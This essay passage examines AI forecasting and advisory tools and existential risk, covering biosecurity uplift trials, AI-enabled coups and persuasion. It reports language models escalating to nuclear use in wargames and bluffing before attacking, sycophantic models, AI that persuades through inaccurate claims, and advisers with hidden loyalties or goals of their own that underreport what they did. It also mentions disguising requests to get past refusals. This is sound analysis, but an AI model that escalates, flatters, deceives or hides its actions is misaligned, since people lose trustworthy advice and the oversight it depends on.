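Finnveden's *Project ideas* gives another reason to begin early. People may agree to rely on a method before they know which side of a controversy it will support, but once its answers contradict their views, they have a motive to reject it. The American and Chinese governments, for instance, might find it easier to choose a shared forecasting system before they have seen its results on which country is ahead.

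Some preparation also has to happen at human speed. If researchers want AI to automate their kind of work, they can record their discussions now as training data. Developers can also train models only on text from before a certain date, then test how well the models forecast what happened afterwards. Forethought recommends concentrating on such work because a later model won't be able to do all of it quickly.

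### Programmes and funding

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, ran one of the first programmes for building these tools, the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Fellows received stipends of $25,000–50,000, shared an office in the San Francisco Bay Area, and built pilot versions of tools for coordination and for finding out what is true. The foundation said this kind of work "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

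Several of the fellows' projects continued after the programme, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply to readers on Forethought's newsletter in early 2026. The foundation had not yet decided whether to run more fellowships. The projects' survival is encouraging but doesn't show that they have improved anyone's decisions.

Other funders have begun to support similar work. fundsforNGOs lists a grant programme with a deadline of 31 May 2026 that covers forecasting systems, tools for verifying knowledge and "epistemic infrastructure", alongside brain-computer interfaces and longevity research.

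### Whether companies will build them anyway

Forethought thinks people could speed up neglected AI applications by many months or even years, because markets take time to react. But if a tool is useful, a company can presumably sell it, so philanthropists who build it may only replace investment that would have come anyway. Cheaper AI may also soon make their work trivial to copy. Forethought accepts part of this objection, and doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades.

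Forecasting tools need little help, since several startups are already competing to build them. But an AI inspector for treaties has hardly any customers until governments sign a treaty that requires one. Forethought therefore advises working on problems that neither more computing power nor commercial interest will solve by itself.

It is sensible for philanthropists to fund tools that companies neglect, but these tools are harder to get adopted. Companies often neglect a tool because few people want to pay for it, and some of those who won't pay may not want to use it even if it is free. Philanthropists can probably make the biggest difference where a tool has a willing user who can't afford to develop it, such as a small agency that works on arms control.

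### Spillovers into dangerous abilities

Work on epistemic tools might also speed up AI in general and so bring the danger forward, as in the last two rows of the table. If the tool arrives three months earlier but the danger also arrives one month earlier, a third of the benefit is lost. If both arrive three months earlier, all of the benefit is lost, and people have less time for every other kind of preparation.

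Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that some applications, such as automated negotiation, are too far from core AI research to affect its speed much. Such applications might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. For applications that would speed up AI progress more, such as automating research, developers would have to weigh the benefits of having them earlier against the time lost because more powerful AI would arrive sooner.

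Finnveden thinks developers can limit spillovers by improving AI's understanding of the world more than its ability to build new technology. Forecasting and policy analysis draw on messy information from many fields, and analysts often have to correct for political bias, whereas engineering usually offers precise models and quick feedback. Methods that improve forecasting and policy analysis may therefore help engineering less. He says he is not confident that this approach would reduce risk. One reason for doubt is that an AI with good judgment in areas without quick feedback might also be good at choosing which AI research to pursue.

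An older objection is that people can't separate good technology from bad. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies are so intertwined that only a halt to all progress would stop the dangerous ones. He added that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". Permanent separation therefore looks hopeless, but five years would be plenty for Forethought, which hopes to change the order of capabilities that might arrive only months apart.

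### Strategy as the last missing ability

Strategic skill may be the last ability AI needs before it could take over the world. If so, Dai's plan to make AI better at strategy could bring the danger and the advice forward by the same amount, as in the row of the timing example that shows no gain.

Defenders of such work reply that developers could build tools that help groups of people with strategy, instead of AI agents that pursue their own strategies. These tools could be slow and expensive, and developers could stop them from acting on their own advice. Defenders also argue that strategic ability will probably improve in many small steps, each with limited effects, so there may be no single missing advance for anyone to supply.

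These precautions restrict the tool but not the ability inside the model. If developers train a model to be a better strategist, somebody can put the same model into a program that lets it act. Finnveden much prefers making better use of abilities a model already has to giving it new ones, because a hostile AI could use abilities that its developers have never managed to draw out. Asking better questions and checking the answers more carefully would give people more of the benefit of a model's strategic ability without making the model a better strategist.

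## Whether better reasoning is enough when a few people can cause catastrophe

However good epistemic tools become, some people will ignore their advice. This matters less while only a few governments can cause a global catastrophe. If thousands of small groups could cause one, persuading nearly all of them might not be enough.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than caution, and that they can't put a ball back once it's drawn.

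His main example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or confiscated all the glass and metal. Sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

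The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
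- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if no black ball would cause an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

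### Which vulnerabilities wisdom would remove

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who causes the devastation.

| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk |
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people who want to destroy |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first can wipe out the other side's nuclear weapons | Powerful states that are afraid to wait |
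| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions than it really is | Millions of people who each do a little damage for their own benefit |

Better reasoning would help most with accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. An AI that checked their assumptions might have caught the mistake. But Bostrom points out that knowing about a risk isn't always enough to stop people from taking it. If physicists in the 1940s had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, American leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

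Wiser majorities could do a lot about "worse global warming", though mostly through laws rather than personal restraint. In this scenario, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of all people. If people became altruistic enough to resist savings of up to 2%, that would prevent disaster only where the saving was between 1% and 2%. A tax or a ban could work for much larger savings, even if a few people evaded it, but countries would still have to agree on it.

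In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, only a few governments would need to change to reduce the danger. It would be much smaller if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But governments that only understood the situation better would still have a reason to strike first, so Bostrom's general solution is a global authority strong enough to stop them.

"Easy nukes" is the hardest case for the proposal. Making most people and governments wiser would not by itself remove the danger, because it comes from the few people who are exceptions.

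### The arithmetic of many actors

It is hard to make a world of many dangerous groups safe by giving them good advice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year.

| Effect of advice | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Cuts the chance by nine-tenths for 99% of the groups | 1.1% | 66% |
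| Cuts the chance to zero for 99% of the groups | 0.1% | 9.5% |

In the middle row, the 100 groups that reject the advice account for about 9% of the remaining risk. The rest comes from the 9,900 groups that accept it, even though each is much safer than before. If perfect advice eliminated the risk from those 9,900 groups, the other 100 would still pose a risk of 9.5% per century. To reduce the total risk to 0.1% per century, the average group's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to fall to about one in a billion per year.

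Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a similar model to estimate how long a civilization with advanced biotechnology would last. One parameter represents the spread of the technology, which he estimated from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and another represents people's psychology and society. Even with optimistic values for the second parameter, the median survival time was decades to centuries. In the middle row of the table, it is about 64 years. These results depend heavily on how likely a capable group is to attack, which nobody has a good way to measure.

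Bostrom is even more pessimistic about changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many people would have to use a new technology to destroy civilization. It might take thousands, or just one. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. If he is right, the table overstates what advice can do, because even a 90% cut in the number of attackers would reduce the risk by only about 17–33%.

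### How much AI helps attackers

The number of groups able to cause catastrophe depends partly on how much AI helps them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared how novices with AI and novices with only the internet performed on computer-based biology tasks. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

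AI has helped much less in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomized trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. About half could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

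So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through most intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial tested mid-2025 models, which are now well out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it often gave them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience to prevent an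 attack.

Evidence on newer models is still limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. The results were not statistically significant, and the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI already is. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that existing models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Stanford biologist Drew Endy told the New York Times that today's chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the danger (reported by the Greek news site Enikos, September 2026). The Times's analysis found more cause for concern in models trained directly on genetic data.

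Greater skill would not raise the risk proportionally, because attackers also need materials, time and a motive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in wet lab skill, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so inexperience with physical work doesn't hold attackers back. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about AI's hacking abilities even before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack suggests that dangerous actors may come to include AI agents, and advice to people would not reach those agents. But neither case shows that a small group could use AI to devastate civilization through computers alone. In biology, Homeland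 Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project on its own.

### Restricting access

The best reply to the arithmetic is that society doesn't have to persuade the dangerous groups. If 99% of people take good advice, they can pass laws, pay for defences and watch for attacks, and these measures also work against the other 1%. Bostrom himself writes that risk assessment can lower the risk if it leads to some other countermeasure. Forethought's proposal includes countermeasures such as DNA screening and early detection of outbreaks.

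Restricting access reduces the number of groups that can attack. If only 100 of the 10,000 groups in the example could get what they needed, the risk would fall to 0.1% per year. This works well when an attack needs something scarce, as nuclear weapons do. Bostrom suggests a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so people would not need to buy their own machines. Harvard's Belfer Center has criticised American rules for not binding all private suppliers. In November 2026 the United States imposed new rules on DNA orders, and experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a Science report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

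OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also restrict access by vetting people who want to use their models' advanced abilities, The Irish Times reports. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points out that people can download open models, change them and run them without any company's oversight. Restrictions also burden honest researchers, because knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may help others make a vaccine. And restrictions can do little about easy nukes, which can be made from widely available ingredients.

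### Building defences

Defences can work against an attacker nobody has identified, and many also protect people from accidents and natural epidemics. In a 2022 comment quoted by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carl Shulman predicts that cheap, widespread detection, barriers and sterilization will make civilization immune to biological threats. He expects this and other advances to bring existential risk close to zero within a few centuries.

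*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* gives reasons to doubt that defence will be so easy. Attackers choose the time and place and can try again after a failure, so defenders must be ready everywhere and succeed every time. Defenders' one advantage is that they have more money and can work openly, but cheaper biotechnology may erode it. Clean air and physical barriers would reduce the problem, since they can stop many pathogens without anyone predicting which one an attacker will use.

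Defence is probably the most attractive of the three responses, because it needs neither secrecy nor much control over people's lives. But developing defences sooner helps only if someone can eventually build them, which isn't always possible. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons, and that for some technologies attack may stay ahead of defence however much both improve.

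### Monitoring and the danger of oppression

Bostrom considers preventive policing for vulnerabilities like easy nukes, where restriction and defence may both fail. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or the police. Monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global output.

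Rare crimes are very hard to detect without accusing innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, or 8,000 people worldwide. A detection system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year would flag about eight million, or 1,000 for every dangerous person.

The larger danger is that a government could misuse such a system. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect a despotic regime from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If bad rulers took control of a world government with these powers, people might never be able to remove them. By Ord's definition, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose the system cut the risk in the example from 66% to 1% per century but had a 5% chance per century of producing a permanent tyranny. The total risk would then be about 6% per century, a large improvement on 66% but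 still far above 0.1%.

Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. He suggests that several independent parties might have to give permission before anyone could use the surveillance system, and that officials might see only the information they needed. He also argues that governments can't wait for a clear threat, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. But a government could later remove the safeguards and keep using the system.

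Monitoring particular laboratories, DNA orders and AI accounts is much less intrusive. It would miss an attack that needed none of these, but it is suited to the biological dangers people can already foresee.

### Combining the three

The research organisation RAND recommends nine layers of protection against AI-enabled biological attacks, including controls on information and materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios that AI has not yet crossed "most dangerous thresholds" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Governments have begun to act on such warnings. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

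Layers of protection could reduce the risk far more than advice alone, and they don't depend on changing attackers' minds. In the example, suppose restriction, defence and monitoring each independently stopped 90% of attacks. The risk would fall from 9.5% per year to about 0.01% per year, or 1% per century. If each stopped about 95%, the risk would be close to 0.1% per century.

But as with treaty inspections, some groups may find a way around every layer. If 1% of them could, those 100 groups alone would keep the risk at about 9.5% per century. Groups backed by a government are the most likely to manage it, since a state can run its own laboratories and exempt them from its rules. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) similarly argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries have to rely mostly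 on deterrence against a state programme.

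## Foresight in the hands of reckless or aggressive actors

Even if only governments could build weapons of mass destruction, they could still use better foresight to plan attacks. Accurate forecasts can help a leader see which attacks will succeed as well as which will fail.

Suppose fighting a war does a leader 40 units of harm and winning it brings him 100 units of benefit. On average, he gains by attacking if his chance of victory is above 40%.

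| True chance of victory | What he believes | Without a forecast | With an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | Attacks, and loses 10 on average | Holds back |
| 60% | 30% | Holds back | Attacks, and gains 20 on average |

The forecast prevents a war if the leader was too confident and causes one if he was too timid, and he is better off either way. If the two mistakes were equally common, accurate forecasts would cause as many wars as they prevented.

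Overconfidence is probably the more common mistake. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If both expect to win, at least one of them is wrong. Iraq's government expected a quick victory when it invaded Iran in 1980, but the war lasted eight years. Argentina's rulers did not expect Britain to fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982.

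But a list of wars will always overrepresent overconfident leaders, because a leader who wrongly holds back starts no war for historians to study. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can also observe the people who don't attack. In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported that players in experimental wargames overestimated their chances of success, and that the most overconfident players were the most likely to attack. These results may not apply to heads of government, who have intelligence agencies to inform them.

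Better forecasts would therefore probably prevent more wars than they started, if leaders believed them and they were more accurate than existing analysis. Russia's government seems to have expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022, and American officials also thought Kyiv might fall within days. A forecast based on the best analysis of the time might have encouraged the invasion.

A good forecast also doesn't stop a reckless leader who leaves others to bear most of the harm. If he values victory at 100 and his personal losses from the war at only 10, he expects to gain 20 even with a 30% chance of winning.

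### Finding every missile

Leaders have so far been very cautious about launching a nuclear attack, because they can't be sure of destroying all of a rival's weapons before it retaliates. Better tracking and prediction could make them less cautious.

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos or by hiding them on submarines and trucks. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that accurate missiles make silos easier to destroy and that better sensors make hidden weapons easier to find. AI could help an attacker combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals to locate a mobile launcher and predict where it will go next.

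An attacker would need extremely high reliability to disarm a rival completely. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per launcher, the chance rises to 90%. That would still be too low for a leader who valued success at 100 and retaliation at −10,000, since he would need to be more than 99% sure of success.

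Better analysis also can't remove some technical obstacles. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so navies find submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. An AI can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. On land, a truck-mounted launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour could be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. The defender can also build decoys and tunnels or feed the attacker false data. One successful trick might protect many launchers at once, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation to find out whether it has been deceived.

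A disarming strike against a large arsenal therefore seems unlikely to become reliable soon, though a country with only a few dozen weapons is more vulnerable. But fear of such a strike is dangerous even if it is unfounded. A government that thinks it might lose its weapons can prepare to launch them as soon as it detects an attack, which leaves very little time to notice a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was a mistake.

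### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI behaves in such crises by having language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament and trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

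All five models escalated to some extent, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and they tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear attacks were rare among the models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose them in about 0.1–0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without this training chose nuclear attack about 7% of the time, and its output once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason.

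The models in that experiment are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three later models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, and both sides moved at the same time.

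At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Rivals backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen a drastic action both times.

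Foresight helped the aggressor in some of these games. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and followed through. Its rivals came to predict this and escalated, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models. This is a simulated version of the timid leader's problem, in which a correct forecast that the other side won't fight back encourages an attack.

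The same forecasts failed badly when GPT-5.2 faced a deadline. It then became far more aggressive and won six of its eight games. In two of these games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing just before GPT-5.2 launched devastating attacks. Forecasts based on an opponent's behavior in quiet periods may be most misleading when that opponent becomes desperate.

These simulations can't show how often AI advice would lead to war, partly because the players had nothing real to lose. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and note that small changes in instructions can affect what models do. Payne told some players that their opportunity might not come again and described one of the leaders as unpredictable, which presumably encouraged boldness. He also tied deadlines to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

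The results are more useful as a warning about testing, because an official who had seen GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have thought it very cautious. But in practice a person receives the AI's advice, and may reject it or, as Rivera and colleagues fear, come to follow it with little thought. Researchers could find out which by asking experienced officials to play the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, but neither study did this.

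### Seizing power at home

Better prediction could also help a small group take over its own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have written about this danger as "AI-enabled coups". If the new rulers could never be removed, the result might be a permanent dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

Coup plotters have always had to guess who would obey them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them obey is only 12%. If plotters could predict which commanders would refuse, and quietly replaced them until every commander had a 99% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey would rise to 82%.

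An accurate forecast might also persuade the plotters to give up, since few people would risk their lives on a 12% chance of success. But they can also use the reasons behind the forecast to improve their odds, then get a new forecast. Planning tools are therefore more worrying than tools that only give a probability.

A leader already in office could use the same methods more slowly, in a series of steps, none of which would have to look like a coup. He might predict which judges would resist him, which protests would grow and which emergency laws the public would tolerate.

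The danger grows if AI can also do the work of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Officials can resign and soldiers can refuse to shoot, but a ruler who had replaced them with obedient machines would no longer have to predict who would disobey.

### Persuasion and confusion

A leader who still needs public support can use AI to win it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people in 18,978 written conversations. In three of their four studies, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

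| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still fell 4.1 points short.

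The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

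Those claims were about equally persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. A government could therefore use such a system to argue for a war as effectively as a scientist could use it to warn of one.

In the fourth study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional fundraisers achieved.

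Most of the effects did not last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the difference in donations had disappeared. A single conversation is unlikely to change a country's politics, but nobody has tested whether years of regular conversations would. The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger's campaign that much attention.

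People who can't persuade the public may settle for confusing it. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes how people could use AI to cast doubt on trustworthy institutions, sabotage fact-checking tools or bury an important report under hundreds of readable but irrelevant ones. Propagandists used to need many willing helpers, who were harder to find the more the propaganda distorted the truth. With AI, they need far fewer. These tactics would weaken tools that depend on public information, including forecasts meant to warn of catastrophe.

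The people who polluted the information might also mislead themselves, if their own AI systems learned from it. A misinformed government with powerful weapons is still dangerous, though in a different way. Forethought also considers the possibility that those responsible would keep accurate information to themselves.

### When potential victims have the tools too

Aggressors would gain much less from foresight if their targets had it too. If both sides trusted the same forecast, the target could offer a concession that left both better off than fighting, as in Fearon's account of bargaining, though conceding would reward the threat.

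Ideally, the target would use the warning to prepare. If better defences or new allies cut the leader's chance of victory in the example from 60% to 35%, attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

Shared tools could also expose a power grab while people can still stop it. Forethought proposes "automated OSINT" (open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information). A reader could click on any news story and see who stands to gain from the events in it, along with the evidence for several explanations. If a president replaced three generals in a month, the tool might show that all three commanded troops near the capital. Everyone would see much the same analysis and know that others could see it, which would make it easier to organise resistance.

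Analysing plots from public sources is difficult because plotters know their own plans and the public doesn't. Forethought accepts that such analysis would be most valuable where people hide the most, and that the tools would give them more reason to release information selectively. Forethought still thinks the tools would do more good than harm, because public sources reveal so much, but says people should revisit this judgement.

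Exposing a planned attack doesn't always prevent it. American officials publicly warned for weeks that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and anyone could look at satellite pictures of the troops. Russia invaded anyway, though the warning gave Ukraine and its allies time to prepare.

### Access, defence and refusal

Much of the risk depends on who gets the tools first. A target warned a year after the attacker starts planning may have no time to build defences. Equal access to a basic version would not solve this if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, because the richest governments and companies could then always forecast better than everyone else. A public institution could reduce the gap by buying high-quality analysis and publishing it, as weather services publish their forecasts.

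The risk also depends on whether a particular kind of foresight is more useful for defence. Early warning of an invasion mostly helps the country under threat, because the attacker already knows its own intentions, while precise tracking of missile launchers mostly helps whoever strikes first. Developers can prioritise early warning, but many abilities serve both attack and defence. For example, a government checking whether its missiles would survive an attack needs nearly the same calculation as a rival planning to destroy them.

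This overlap also makes it hard for an AI adviser to refuse dangerous requests. It could decline to plan a coup or choose targets for a surprise attack, but a user could disguise the request as a defensive exercise or split it into harmless-looking parts. Rivera and colleagues cite research showing that people can remove a model's safety training quite easily. Refusal would therefore mostly stop careless or poorly equipped users, unless developers also controlled who could obtain and modify the model.

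A rule of refusal can also hurt a peaceful country. If only that country's adviser refused to consider force, a rival could exploit this, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in the games without deadlines. A better rule would let the adviser help with defence and credible deterrence but not with starting a war. For now, mainly the companies that build the models decide where that line lies. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, these companies could influence public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

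## Whether AI advisers can be trusted

A leader who wants to avoid catastrophe can still cause one by following bad advice. If governments relied on AI advisers for their most important decisions, a flawed adviser might do more harm than the human mistakes it prevented would have done. Critics therefore object that AI advice would only move existential risk to the advisers. Dai, for example, warns that better strategy could help a hostile AI take power.

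Some invented numbers illustrate how trustworthy an adviser would have to be. Suppose existential risk is 20% per century without the adviser, 2% with a trustworthy one and 90% with an untrustworthy one. If p is the chance that the adviser is untrustworthy, the total risk with the adviser is 2% × (1 − p) + 90% × p. The last column of the table shows the case in which a trustworthy adviser would remove all other risk.

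| Chance that the adviser is untrustworthy | Total risk per century | Total risk if a trustworthy adviser leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 18% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.09% |

Using the adviser lowers the risk if the chance that it is untrustworthy is below about 20%. But that chance would have to be below about 0.11% to bring the total risk down to 0.1% per century and end the time of perils, even if a trustworthy adviser removed every other danger.

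Defenders could reply that people would run most of this risk only once. If an adviser has a 5% chance of being untrustworthy and there are no other dangers, the risk of catastrophe in the first century is 4.5%. An untrustworthy adviser would probably have caused a catastrophe by then, so survivors could trust theirs more, and by the third century the risk would be only about 0.05%. But the risk falls this way only if people keep the same adviser, because each new model brings back some of the doubt. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within three months.

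### Five ways for trust to fail

An adviser can mislead people for very different reasons, and a test that reveals one problem may miss the others.

| Problem | What the user sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A wrong answer that looks like any other | Questions with known answers that the model could not have learned in training |
| Sycophancy | Agreement, with good reasons for what the user already wanted | The same question from users with opposite opinions |
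| Influence by the developer | Normal advice, except where the developer's interests are at stake | Pairs of questions that differ only in whether the answer affects the developer |
| Hidden loyalty to a faction | Good advice until the faction stands to gain from bad advice | Outsiders' inspection of the training data and the inside of the model |
| Goals of the AI's own | Good advice, perhaps with incomplete reports of what the AI did | Independent records of its actions, compared with its reports |

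In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests another test that could detect any of the five. People would talk to the AI about a subject, and researchers would then ask them related factual questions. If they did worse than people who had not talked to the AI, it would be misleading them, whatever the reason. The test requires questions with known answers, so it can't be used on advice about values.

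### Experiments on sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best studied of these problems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

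Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a more candid one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. In a related experiment, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so sycophancy would be worrying in an official adviser with a reputation for neutrality.

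Even a perfectly logical person can be misled by sycophancy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three are even. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two will feel more confident after the AI offers 8-10-12, although that example fits both the guess and the real rule. An example like 2-8-14 would expose the mistake.

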